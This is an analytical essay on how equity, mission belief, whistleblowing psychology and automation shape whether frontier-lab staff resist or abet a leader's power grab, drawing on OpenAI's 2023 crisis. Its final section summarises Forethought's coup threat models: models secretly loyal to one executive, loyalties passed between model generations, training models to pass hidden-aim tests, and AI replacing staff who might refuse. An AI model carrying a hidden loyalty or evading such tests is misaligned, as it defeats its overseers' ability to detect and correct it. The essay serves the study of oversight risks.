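Employees normally keep their vested equity whatever they do next. In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and to keep the agreement itself secret. OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused, a condition few people knew about until they left. The documents also allowed it to exclude former staff from tender offers, which would have left them unable to sell their equity.

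Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned in April 2024. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million as a result, which he said made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He remained free to criticise the company, and within weeks he was helping to organise the Right to Warn letter.

The day after Piper's first article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity units. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do. If so, he was not being deceitful, but nobody had made sure he understood a rule affecting every employee's equity.

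OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their units, and it released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would also let current and former employees take part in share sales on equal terms.

These agreements are better evidence of deliberate pressure than the study of stock options, because their purpose is explicit in the wording. They can explain little about November 2023, since most employees who signed the staff letter had probably never seen an exit agreement. The agreements silenced people who had already left, which kept information from remaining staff, directors and the public. No count is available of how many former employees signed one, so we can't tell whether Kokotajlo was one of several who refused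 or almost the only one.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an OpenAI employee in November 2023 holds $2 million of units and cares only about money. One person's threat to leave would hardly change the outcome, so suppose also that the employee and several hundred similar colleagues decide together whether to accept Sam Altman's dismissal or threaten to leave.

If they accept it, the board wins. The employee thinks there is a 50% chance that the share sale goes ahead under a new chief executive and the units stay worth $2 million, and a 50% chance that the company declines and the units fall to $400,000. Accepting is therefore worth $1.2 million on average.

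If the staff threaten to leave and the board gives in, the leader returns and the employee's units are worth $2 million. If the board refuses, everyone moves to Microsoft at matched pay, but the employee values Microsoft's verbal promise to replace the units at only $800,000. With a 60% chance that the board gives in, the threat is worth 0.6 × $2 million + 0.4 × $800,000, or $1.52 million, so the employee supports it. With a 20% chance, the threat is worth only $1.04 million, and the employee accepts the dismissal.

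The choice flips when the chance of the board giving in is one third. Changing the other assumptions moves that point a long way:

| Situation | Value of accepting the dismissal | Value of moving to Microsoft | The threat pays if the chance of the board giving in is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $1.2 million | $800,000 | 33% |
| 90% chance that the sale survives under a new chief executive | $1.84 million | $800,000 | 87% |
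| No offer from Microsoft, so staff must find other jobs | $1.2 million | $300,000 | 53% |
| Microsoft certain to replace the units in full | $1.2 million | $2 million | 0% |

Microsoft's offer made the threat attractive at lower odds of success because staff would lose less if it failed. If they trusted the offer completely, it removed the financial risk. The board could also have changed their incentives. If Thrive had promised on Friday to buy the units whoever ran the company, a purely self-interested employee would have supported the threat only if almost sure it would succeed. Thrive might well have refused, but a board that plans to dismiss a chief executive just before a share sale has good reason to ask for such a promise.

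Suppose the employee also believes the leader has broken the charter. With a 60% chance of success, the threat is worth $320,000 more than accepting the dismissal, so the employee will side with the board only if upholding the charter is worth at least that much to them. For a colleague with $10 million of units and the same expectations, the figure is $1.6 million. Employees with larger holdings give up more money by acting on principle, although someone that wealthy may also feel the loss less.

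The calculation is less persuasive as an account of each employee's decision to sign. If one more signature raises the chance of the board giving in by a tenth of a percentage point, signing is worth only $1,200 to the employee with $2 million of units. Fear of standing out, or a wish to support colleagues, could easily outweigh that. Money may explain why most employees preferred the same outcome much better than it explains why each of them signed.

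One whistleblower's disclosure can lower the share price on its own. If the price falls by 20%, a whistleblower with $2 million of units loses $400,000. Equity should therefore discourage an individual from exposing a leader more than it encourages an individual to join a mass letter. The insider with the best evidence is often a senior employee, who holds even more equity.

### How much the stakes have grown

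OpenAI's later share sales have dwarfed the one that was pending in 2023.

| OpenAI share sale | Valuation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | About $27 billion | Not public |
| Pending in November 2023 | $86 billion | Up to $1 billion planned, possibly more |
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion |

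In the 2024 sale, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share, and only people whose grants were more than two years old could sell, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Negi, in *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion in total, and the other sellers received an average of about $8 million each.

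金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reported that OpenAI, rather than outside investors, bought the employees' shares in 2026. The head of Caplight, a firm that tracks private share prices, told the outlet's source that companies come under pressure to arrange such sales when staff have held vested shares for a long time. That pressure gives staff some influence over the leadership, but the leadership has more influence over staff because it helps decide whether a sale takes place, who may take part and how much each person may sell. An employee who hopes to buy a house with money from the next sale has a reason to stay on good terms with management, even without a clause like the one Kokotajlo refused.

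Individual holdings are rarely public, but evidence at the 2026 trial showed that Greg Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion and that Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher who once led its work on mission alignment, had more than $10 million. A 10% change in OpenAI's value would change Brockman's stake by about $3 billion and Achiam's by at least $1 million. Each might feel strongly about the sum he could gain or lose, but only Brockman's is large enough to fund a serious campaign against a board.

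Differences on this scale could also cause resentment. *Skyrocketing CEO pay can lead to huge corporate culture problems* (Lazarus, 2025) covers research linking large pay gaps between chief executives and workers to more whistleblowing. The link may be weaker at a lab where many of the less wealthy staff are millionaires. It would also be an odd fit for Altman, who testified in 2023 that he had no equity.

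Lichtenberg reports from Anthropic's securities filing that each of the company's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. The filing also describes 846.8 million shares in a public benefit fund as about 5% of the company, so each founder owns roughly 1.4%, or about $1.4 billion for every $100 billion that Anthropic is worth.

Anthropic's employees have tended to keep their shares. In a tender offer completed in April 2026 at a reported valuation of $350 billion, staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*. Investors had been ready to spend $5 billion to $6 billion, and 金融界 suggests that some employees expected a better price after the stock market listing. Employees who kept their shares may have been confident in the company or only in the listing, but either way they had more of their wealth at risk if a scandal broke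 before they could sell.

### Why wealth might make staff more independent

Someone who has already sold shares has less to lose from a fall in the price and can live for years without a salary. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. If the employee in the worked example had sold half their units before the dispute, their financial reason to oppose the board would have fallen from $320,000 to $160,000. The money from the sale might also have made them less afraid of losing their job.

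This is a serious argument against treating shareholders as captives, and it probably holds best for long-serving employees. A recruit who joined a year ago may have a large grant on paper but no right to sell it. So the employees who can best afford to resist a leader are those who have worked with that leader longest. They may have stayed because they trust the leadership, but they also know the most about its conduct. And since rich employees can afford to resign, some may leave rather than stay and fight.

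A public listing helps staff become independent of management. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Once any initial restrictions on sales expire, employees can sell vested shares without waiting for the leadership to arrange a tender offer. But a public market reacts to bad news within minutes, so anyone thinking of exposing a problem can see the likely cost change daily with the share price.

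Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars to charity, and that the company would match their gifts. A founder who keeps the pledge will be left with roughly 0.3% of the company, and so will personally gain much less from a higher share price than they would have with their original stake.

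Employees who pledge their shares to charity still have a reason to protect the price. A donor who plans to fund malaria treatment or AI safety research may see a fall in the share price as lives lost or research abandoned. If the company matches the gift share for share, the charity loses twice as much from that fall as it would on the donor's gift alone. An employee who would be ashamed to stay silent for personal gain might find it easier to do so for a good cause. This problem doesn't apply to shares the charity has already sold, because the proceeds no longer depend on what happens to the lab.

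Silence can hurt an investment, because a leader's secret breach can grow until it leads to lawsuits, a government ban or the loss of major customers. Employees who expect to own shares for ten years should want to prevent that, and could therefore support a board that acts early. This holds only if they think the misconduct will come out eventually. Someone who expects it to stay secret, or who plans to sell soon, has an incentive to keep quiet. If the directors can correct the problem before it becomes a scandal, reporting it to them privately can both stop the misconduct and protect the value of the shares, so a trustworthy channel to the board may matter most to staff with shares.

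### Whether employees' shares carry votes

In Pagano and Volpin's theory, workers with enough voting shares can block a takeover directly. Staff at the leading labs lack the votes to control who becomes a director. OpenAI's profit units gave employees no vote in 2023. Google grants its employees a class of Alphabet stock that carries no votes. Meta's staff receive voting shares, but Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes.

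Before its listing, Anthropic let ordinary shareholders elect two of the seven directors, and Dario and Daniela Amodei held those seats, according to loops. Since the listing, the founders' special share has outvoted the ordinary Class A shares, whose holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing. Employees who own Class A shares are in the same position as any member of the public, so their influence on the leadership comes from their work and their willingness to stop doing it.

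The exception is the Class E stock that Anthropic issues to employees, which pays nothing but carries votes on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". Employees who hold it will often own valuable Class A shares as well, so separating the vote from the money may not lead them to judge a question on its merits. If the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust disagreed over a decision that would lower the share price, employees would be voting on the value of their own savings.

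## Mission and loyalty: experiments and surveys

Belief in a lab's purpose could lead employees to help a leader break the rules even if they own no shares, or to report that leader despite holding millions in shares. Psychologists have tested both possibilities on people outside the labs, and a few surveys of lab staff have covered what they know and fear.

### Loyalty to a colleague and loyalty to humanity

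*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five studies of how moral values affect people's willingness to report wrongdoing. The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first study, 83 people answered questions on whether they valued fairness or loyalty more, then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who preferred fairness were more willing to report, but the correlation was only 0.28, so the preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness to report.

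Two experiments then tried to shift the preference. The first randomly assigned 142 participants to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or why loyalty matters more than justice. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to report was 4.98 in the justice group and 4.47 in the loyalty group. The second repeated this with 151 people, but presented the essays as a separate study so that participants wouldn't guess the purpose. The averages were 4.67 and 4.30. The effect sizes (the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of answers) were 0.47 and 0.36. An effect of 0.36 means that a random member of the justice group would be more willing to report than a random member of the loyalty group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the essays made no difference.

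In the experiment with 142 people, average willingness to report wrongdoing fell from 5.42 when the wrongdoer was a stranger to 4.31 when it was a close friend. That drop was about twice the effect of the essays. The essays hardly changed willingness to report strangers, but they made a difference of 0.69 points for a friend and 0.88 for a relative. If lab staff are similar, the people closest to a leader are the least willing to report that leader, and an appeal to principle would influence those people most.

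Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to describe a time when they had reported someone they knew, or had decided not to. Coders found that 44 of the 61 people who had reported someone cited fairness as a reason, compared with only 4 of the 74 who had not. About half of those who had not reported cited loyalty. People may have revised their motives in hindsight, so the last study, with 157 participants, measured behaviour. Participants wrote about either fairness or loyalty, then saw careless work that another worker had supposedly submitted. The fairness group was more inclined to say that this worker had broken the rules and to recommend a ban (4.36 against 3.72, an effect size of 0.37). Participants risked nothing by reporting the worker, whereas a lab employee could lose their career and friends.

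Loyalty can also be a reason to speak up. In 2020 Sophie Zhang, whom Facebook had recently fired, leaked a memo alleging that the company let politicians misuse its platform. She described a conflict "between my loyalties to the company and my loyalties to the world". *Conflicting Loyalties* (Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) starts from her case and tests whether abstract thinking brings the wider loyalty to mind. In one experiment, the researchers showed 192 people similar careless work and told them it was either a day or a year old, because distance in time tends to make people think more abstractly. Among participants who had written about loyalty, willingness to report was higher for the old work (5.09) than for the recent work (4.44). Among those who had written about fairness, it was lower for the old work (4.76) than for the recent work (5.41).

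These results weaken the earlier ones. Neither this experiment nor a larger one with 393 people found a significant overall difference between the fairness and loyalty essays. The evidence for the newer theory is also weak. The two groups responded differently to the age of the work, but the rise within the loyalty group was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction.

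The third study by van Houwelingen and colleagues is the most relevant to a lab that says it works for humanity. They asked 355 people how closely they identified with all humanity and how acceptable whistleblowing was in two imaginary cases. The correlation was effectively zero (0.06), although the researchers found a connection among people who cared more about loyalty. Concern for humanity therefore seems a weak safeguard. A specific rule may work better, because staff can tell when somebody has broken it.

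An employee can report a problem and still remain attached to the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, lists Shane Jones of Microsoft among its named cases. Jones complained internally, and then to regulators and the public, that the company's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft changed the product, and Jones still worked there in March 2026.

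### Breaking rules for the company's sake

Employees sometimes do wrong without expecting to gain anything themselves. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, studied unethical acts meant to benefit the employer, such as misleading the public to make the company look good. They predicted that employees who identified strongly with their employer would commit more of these acts, and that the link would be stronger among those who believed in repaying good treatment. Two field studies supported the second prediction. Employees who both identified with the company and felt they owed it something were the most likely to act unethically on its behalf.

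In KSL's *Professor*, Bingham said that conscientious people who like to please are more likely to do unethical things and justify them "because they believe in their company". In BYU News' *Why employees do bad things companies they love*, he gave the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and called it a "high-mission, strong-values organization". *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the possible harms of identifying strongly with an employer, warns that people with little identity outside work may suppress their disagreement.

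Frontier labs offer their staff a cause and very high pay, so many employees probably feel the combination that Umphress and colleagues describe. An engineer might leave an awkward result out of a safety report and think of it as helping the team. But the studies were done in ordinary workplaces and found only an association with acts that help the company. An insider power grab helps a leader, possibly at the company's expense. Staff loyal to the company would have a reason to assist only if they believed the leader's interests and the company's were the same.

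The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher think belief in a cause played a similar role in the best-known experiments on obedience. At Yale in the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give a man electric shocks for wrong answers, in 30 steps up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the man was an accomplice. In one standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts. Milgram concluded that people under an authority stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. Haslam and Reicher think the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed the science was worthwhile.

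Their best evidence comes from the experimenter's script. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter worked through four prompts, including an appeal to the needs of the experiment and, last, an order telling the volunteer there was no choice but to continue. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, nobody who heard the order carried on. But because the order came last, only the most reluctant volunteers heard it. Haslam and Reicher addressed this objection in a 2014 online experiment that compared the prompts separately, and the appeal to the needs of the experiment again worked better than the order. However, the participants were only choosing unkind words to describe groups of people, which is much easier to continue with than apparently hurting a man in the next room.

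Other researchers doubt that devotion to science did much to make Milgram's volunteers obey. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied recordings of what the volunteers said straight after their sessions. The most common explanation from those who had obeyed was that they hadn't believed the man was coming to harm, and they seldom mentioned the value of the research. Haslam and Reicher replied that this trust in the experimenter is itself a result of identifying with him, which may be true but makes their theory harder to refute. Gina Perry, who worked through Milgram's archive, argues that many volunteers suspected a trick. If she is right, the experiments are weaker evidence about obedience or devotion than either side supposes.

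If Milgram was right, an engineer would switch off a log simply because the chief executive said to, whereas Haslam and Reicher's account implies that the chief executive would have to connect the instruction to the mission. Hollander and Turowetz's recordings suggest that the engineer might instead assume somebody responsible has already checked that it's safe, which seems at least as likely in a large company.

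Two of Milgram's less famous variations bear more directly on a fight between a leader and a board. In one, two experimenters disagreed in front of the volunteer about whether to go on. None of the 20 volunteers reached the end, and 18 stopped at the point where the disagreement began. In the other, the volunteer did a minor task while someone else pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. The first result suggests that a board might be able to halt a training run just by openly contradicting the chief executive, provided that staff regard both as legitimate authorities. OpenAI's staff no longer regarded the directors that way by the Monday of the 2023 crisis. The second result suggests that someone who only books the computing time may go along with something they would refuse to do themselves.

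### Two readings of OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and commits to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone. If a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project", typically when that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI writes that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

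When Helen Toner said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, staff were so angry that they repeated the remark in their letter. One explanation is that they no longer believed in the Charter, which puts humanity first and provides for a day when the company should stop competing, so that the company's own survival comes second. Staff who believed this could have told Toner that she was wrong about the circumstances, but they would hardly have treated the idea itself as proof that directors were unfit.

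Later events give this explanation a little support. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles without the promise to stop and assist, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* notes that the line about a duty to humanity is missing too. OpenAI left the old Charter online, and no joint staff protest about the new text has come to light. But most employees by then had joined after 2023, so their silence is weak evidence about the people who signed the letter.

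The other explanation is that staff thought the company's survival served the Charter. OpenAI had promised to help a careful rival that was close to AGI, but that promise did not extend to letting the company fall apart and its researchers scatter to Microsoft and start-ups, none of which had committed to the Charter. Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who testified in 2026, gave roughly this reason for signing. The directors' brief merger talks with Anthropic were closer to what OpenAI had promised, but the Charter would have called for such a step only if Anthropic had been close to AGI.

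On the text alone, Toner was right that the mission could outlive the company, and the staff had a good case that a collapse that weekend would not serve it well. But the phrase "our mission and company" in their letter suggests that many of them weren't weighing the mission against the company. It implies that nobody could harm one without harming the other, as we would expect from people who identify strongly with their employer. People who can't imagine the mission without the company have no mission-based reason to act against the company, however sincerely they believe in the mission. Some of the anger may also have been about losing their jobs, not about the Charter.

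### Hiring, friendship and the race

Recruitment fills a lab with people who believe in its purpose, and it can also select for belief in its leader. Altman said in a 2023 podcast interview that he still approved every hire at OpenAI. A chief executive who does this can end up with personally loyal staff without seeking them, because candidates who admire the company's direction will often admire the person who set it. Candidates also select themselves. Someone who thinks nobody should build such powerful AI probably won't apply, so most recruits have already accepted that a dangerous technology is safer if the right people control it. They can easily come to think that those people should have some freedom with the rules.

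A lab that recruits people for their worries about safety can instead end up with staff who side with the formal rules over its leaders. These employees know what the safety framework is for and may have taken the job to enforce it. Their influence depends on where in the lab they work, because a safety researcher who never sees the finance department's records or the board's papers can't object to what is in them.

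Friendships complicate this further, because the AI safety community in the San Francisco area is small and its members often live and work together. When the foundation Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis now lead Anthropic, and Christiano is a director of the OpenAI Foundation. If people are as reluctant to report friends as Waytz and colleagues found, close ties protect wrongdoers. Such ties also help people gather quickly, as in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff spent Friday evening in one another's homes.

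Friends can also make dissent easier. An employee who is unsure whether a practice is normal can ask a housemate at another lab, who may also know of a job. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI founder Karl Koch described a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct. Koch said the employee needed a friend's introduction to find a lawyer who knew whistleblowing law. Secrecy limits how much friends can help. In the same episode, the host, Nathan Labenz, recalled a former OpenAI employee writing that he often couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on. Friends in that position may keep trusting each other without knowing what the other is doing.

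Belief in an AI race gives staff the best excuse for breaking rules, and it predates OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which protests the company's restructuring, quotes a message Altman wrote before OpenAI existed. He reasoned that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

Suppose an employee thinks that skipping a two-month safety review would cut a rival's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but add 2 points to the chance that their own lab causes a disaster. If p is the chance that the rival's victory would end in an equally bad disaster, skipping the review avoids 5p points of risk and adds 2, so the employee will favour skipping it whenever p is above 40%. These numbers are hypothetical, but real employees would also have to guess, and their estimate of p would mostly reflect their opinion of other people's character.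 Leaders can raise that estimate by repeatedly describing their rivals as reckless, without presenting any evidence about the review.

The same belief can make an employee stricter about the rules. Someone who wants their lab to win because it is more careful than the others loses that reason once the lab starts skipping reviews. They may also expect rivals to hear about the shortcut and copy it, which would cancel the 5-point gain and leave only the added danger. Staff who see the rules as what makes their lab better than its rivals can be expected to defend them.

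### What lab staff say in surveys

A representative survey could show how many frontier-lab staff hold each of these views, but none appears to be public. The most relevant figures are interim results from AIWI's survey of lab insiders, which Koch gave to The Cognitive Revolution. In that survey, 55% of respondents did not know about the internal reporting policy that their company claims to have. More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and about half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. None were confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

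Some respondents didn't know whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board. A board can't rely on staff to warn it about the chief executive if they think doing so is forbidden. The respondents' doubt is understandable, since Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, says the company dropped him from the testing programme because he had gone to the board.

AIWI sent survey links through its own network and then invited any lab employee to take part, so nobody can calculate a response rate. The sample may also have been too small for precise estimates. If 20 people had answered, 55% would be 11 of them, and the true share could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters even if AIWI had picked them at random. People who answer a survey about whistleblowing have probably thought about it more than their colleagues have, so ignorance of reporting channels may be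 even more common than the survey suggests, and distrust of those channels less common.

AIWI later designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI, and includes questions about the industry that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI was still collecting responses in June 2026, and no results appear to be public. Participants may skip any question, including the name of their employer. This protects them, but it will make it hard to compare the labs or correct for too many replies from one of them.

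AIWI's interviews help explain the ignorance. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* found it "uncomfortable to inquire" directly about the company's procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, for using the official channel. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that reports at OpenAI go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

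Silence seems to be common among AI workers more broadly. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of respondents had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The concerns could be about safety, capability or accuracy, so the survey counts letting an exaggerated sales claim pass the same as hiding a dangerous test result. Many of the respondents may also never have worked at a frontier lab.

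In the same survey, 72% said they would support a pause in AI capabilities, but at most about a quarter of any lab's staff signed the milder *Pacing the Frontier*. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, or the survey may have revealed opinions that employees won't put their names to. Earlier, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report for the US government whose co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate".

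People may also be wrong about why they stay silent. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a later survey by Dungan, Young and Waytz of 150 people from many professions. Participants predicted that features of the organisation would largely decide whether people reported wrongdoing, but those features mattered much less than they expected, and loyalty and concern for others mattered more. A lab employee who says they kept quiet for fear of being blacklisted may be right about the danger and still overlook how much they didn't want to hurt their team.

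No published result covers the choice OpenAI's staff faced in 2023. Researchers could use a list experiment to ask about it without requiring anyone to reveal their own answer to it. Half of a lab's staff would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would do the same with those four plus a fifth, such as "I would keep taking instructions from a chief executive whom the board had lawfully dismissed." If the averages were 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of staff would agree with the fifth statement, and in most cases nobody could tell which ones. But the method needs many people. With 200 in each half, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points either way.

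## Whether staff consent still matters when AI does the work

The staff revolt at OpenAI and the Market Basket strike succeeded because the companies needed the people who were protesting. A chief executive who could get the same work from AI systems would need the consent of fewer people and have less to fear from those who objected.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out this danger in detail. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to AI more capable than people. The paper is about seizing a whole country, which is far more ambitious than evading a board, but it names the heads of AI companies among the most likely culprits, and part of its argument concerns what could happen inside a lab.

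Even dictators have historically relied on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse an order. Forethought regards their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's jobs, and developers could train it to obey one person or a small group. A leader with such a workforce would no longer have to win anyone over, so this check would weaken as leaders needed fewer people.

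Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, where a model appears to serve everyone but covertly serves one person. Building such a loyalty into a prominent model currently takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems did the research, an executive could have them do all of that work. Each generation of models could then pass the loyalty to the next, until governments and armies were using models that answered to the executive.

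In one of Forethought's scenarios, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would harm productivity. This argument might happen years before anyone thinks of misusing the system. If later told to plant a secret loyalty, the system would do it, because doing so is unethical but not illegal.

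All of this is scenario analysis, and no lab leader is known to have replaced staff with AI to avoid their objections. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the risks depended on AI far more capable than the models of the time. Models have improved greatly since, which makes the scenarios more relevant but doesn't confirm them. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working, at roughly 40% each, which multiply to 16%. The estimate shows how seriously he takes the danger, but it rests on rough guesses.

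### More code from AI, and more employees

Labs have already handed much of their programming to AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the company's model, Claude, wrote about 90% of the code on most teams there. AI's share of research is harder to measure because there is no agreed way to count good ideas or well-chosen experiments.

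Labs still kept hiring, and OpenAI planned to grow to 8,000 employees in 2026 while other companies were laying people off and often citing AI as the reason, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). Most of the recruits were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. So OpenAI expected to need more engineers and researchers even as AI took over more of their tasks.

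These facts are compatible because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose engineers once wrote all of a lab's code and now write a tenth of it, but spend as long as before on each line they write. The same number of engineers can support ten times as much code. If the lab wants twenty times as much, it has to double its engineering staff, even though AI writes 90% of the code.

Headcount is a poor measure of how much a leader depends on staff consent, because a lab could hire thousands of salespeople while the number of people needed to train a new model fell from 200 to 20. The growth in headcount in 2026 is good evidence that labs had not yet automated most of their jobs, but weak evidence about whether they had automated the few jobs that matter most to an insider power grab.

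The labs also intend to automate further. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's registration statement, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Employees who want to keep a human check on the process would be asking the company to give up some of the speed it thinks it needs to survive.

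### Whose loyalty would count

Most of a lab's employees could neither make a secret change to a model nor detect one. Davidson thinks the people who work on post-training, the later stages of training that give a model its personality and goals, are best placed. Plotters would ideally also recruit the team that tests models for hidden aims. But if the post-training team could read the code for those tests, it could train the model to pass them without the testers' help. He therefore wants labs to keep the two teams' work separate, though he admits he knows little about how labs are organised.

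Staff would also lose their ability to check the leadership's work if they had to use weaker AI than their leaders. When Forethought was writing, many employees could use new models months before the public, including versions with few safeguards. Forethought expects labs to restrict this access as models become more dangerous, while chief executives demand unmonitored use for themselves on grounds such as productivity or legal risk. Executives could also direct more computing power to their own projects.

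Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows part of this pattern. The company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and limited it to its own staff and selected outside organisations. This created a gap in access between the lab and the public but, as far as anyone outside knows, not between the lab's leaders and employees.

The table below shows how the chance that a plot is exposed depends on how many people know about it, assuming each decides independently whether to expose it. In one column, each person has a 5% chance of doing so within a year, and in the other the chance is 1%, as if the leader had picked people for their loyalty.

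| People who know | Chance of exposure if each has a 5% chance | Chance of exposure if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |

A leader relying on 50 ordinary employees would almost certainly be exposed, while one with three hand-picked helpers would probably avoid exposure for a year. Automation could help a leader both by shrinking the group and by letting the leader be selective about who remains.

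Two things make the leader's position worse than the table suggests. The first is that the risk of exposure builds up over time. If each of ten loyal people has a 1% chance of exposing the plot each year, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will do so within five years. Davidson points out that a secret loyalty could also come to light long after training. If somebody has kept a copy of the model, a better test might reveal what the lab did. He thinks the risk of being caught, including by the company's own employees, could deter executives until quite late in AI's development.

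The other is that people in a small group know more. Fifty engineers who each see a fragment of the work may never realise what it is for, but three people who do all of it almost certainly will. If one of the three spoke out, they would also have better evidence than almost any whistleblower so far. Davidson expects a lab would fail if it told all its staff about a planned coup and asked them to keep quiet, because they have lives and friends outside the company. That is surely right, but a competent plotter would tell as few of them as possible.

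### What a walkout would cost the company

OpenAI's staff could threaten the board in 2023 because the company would have been worth little without them. Its models would have kept working for a while, but hardly anyone would have been left to repair or improve them.

Labs now have more assets that departing employees can't take with them. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October 2026, and Zinner reports that the company expected to net about $117 billion more from its November share offering and a concurrent private sale. That money could pay for replacements, or for enough computing power to have AI do the work instead. But by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it can't go long without revenue.

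The strength of a threat to leave depends on whether other work can continue without the jobs humans still do. If a walkout stopped work worth $1 billion a month and the company needed a year to replace the people who left, it would lose $12 billion. If AI could carry on with 90% of the work, the loss would fall to $1.2 billion, which a determined leader might accept. But if the remaining 10% included repairing the computing clusters or approving releases, all the work might still stop, bringing the loss back to $12 billion. Far fewer people could also carry out the threat, much as 2% of Market Basket's employees were enough to empty its shelves.

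Each remaining employee could therefore become more powerful as automation advances, at least until AI can do the last few jobs too. A leader who expected this would try to automate those jobs first or give them to people they trust.

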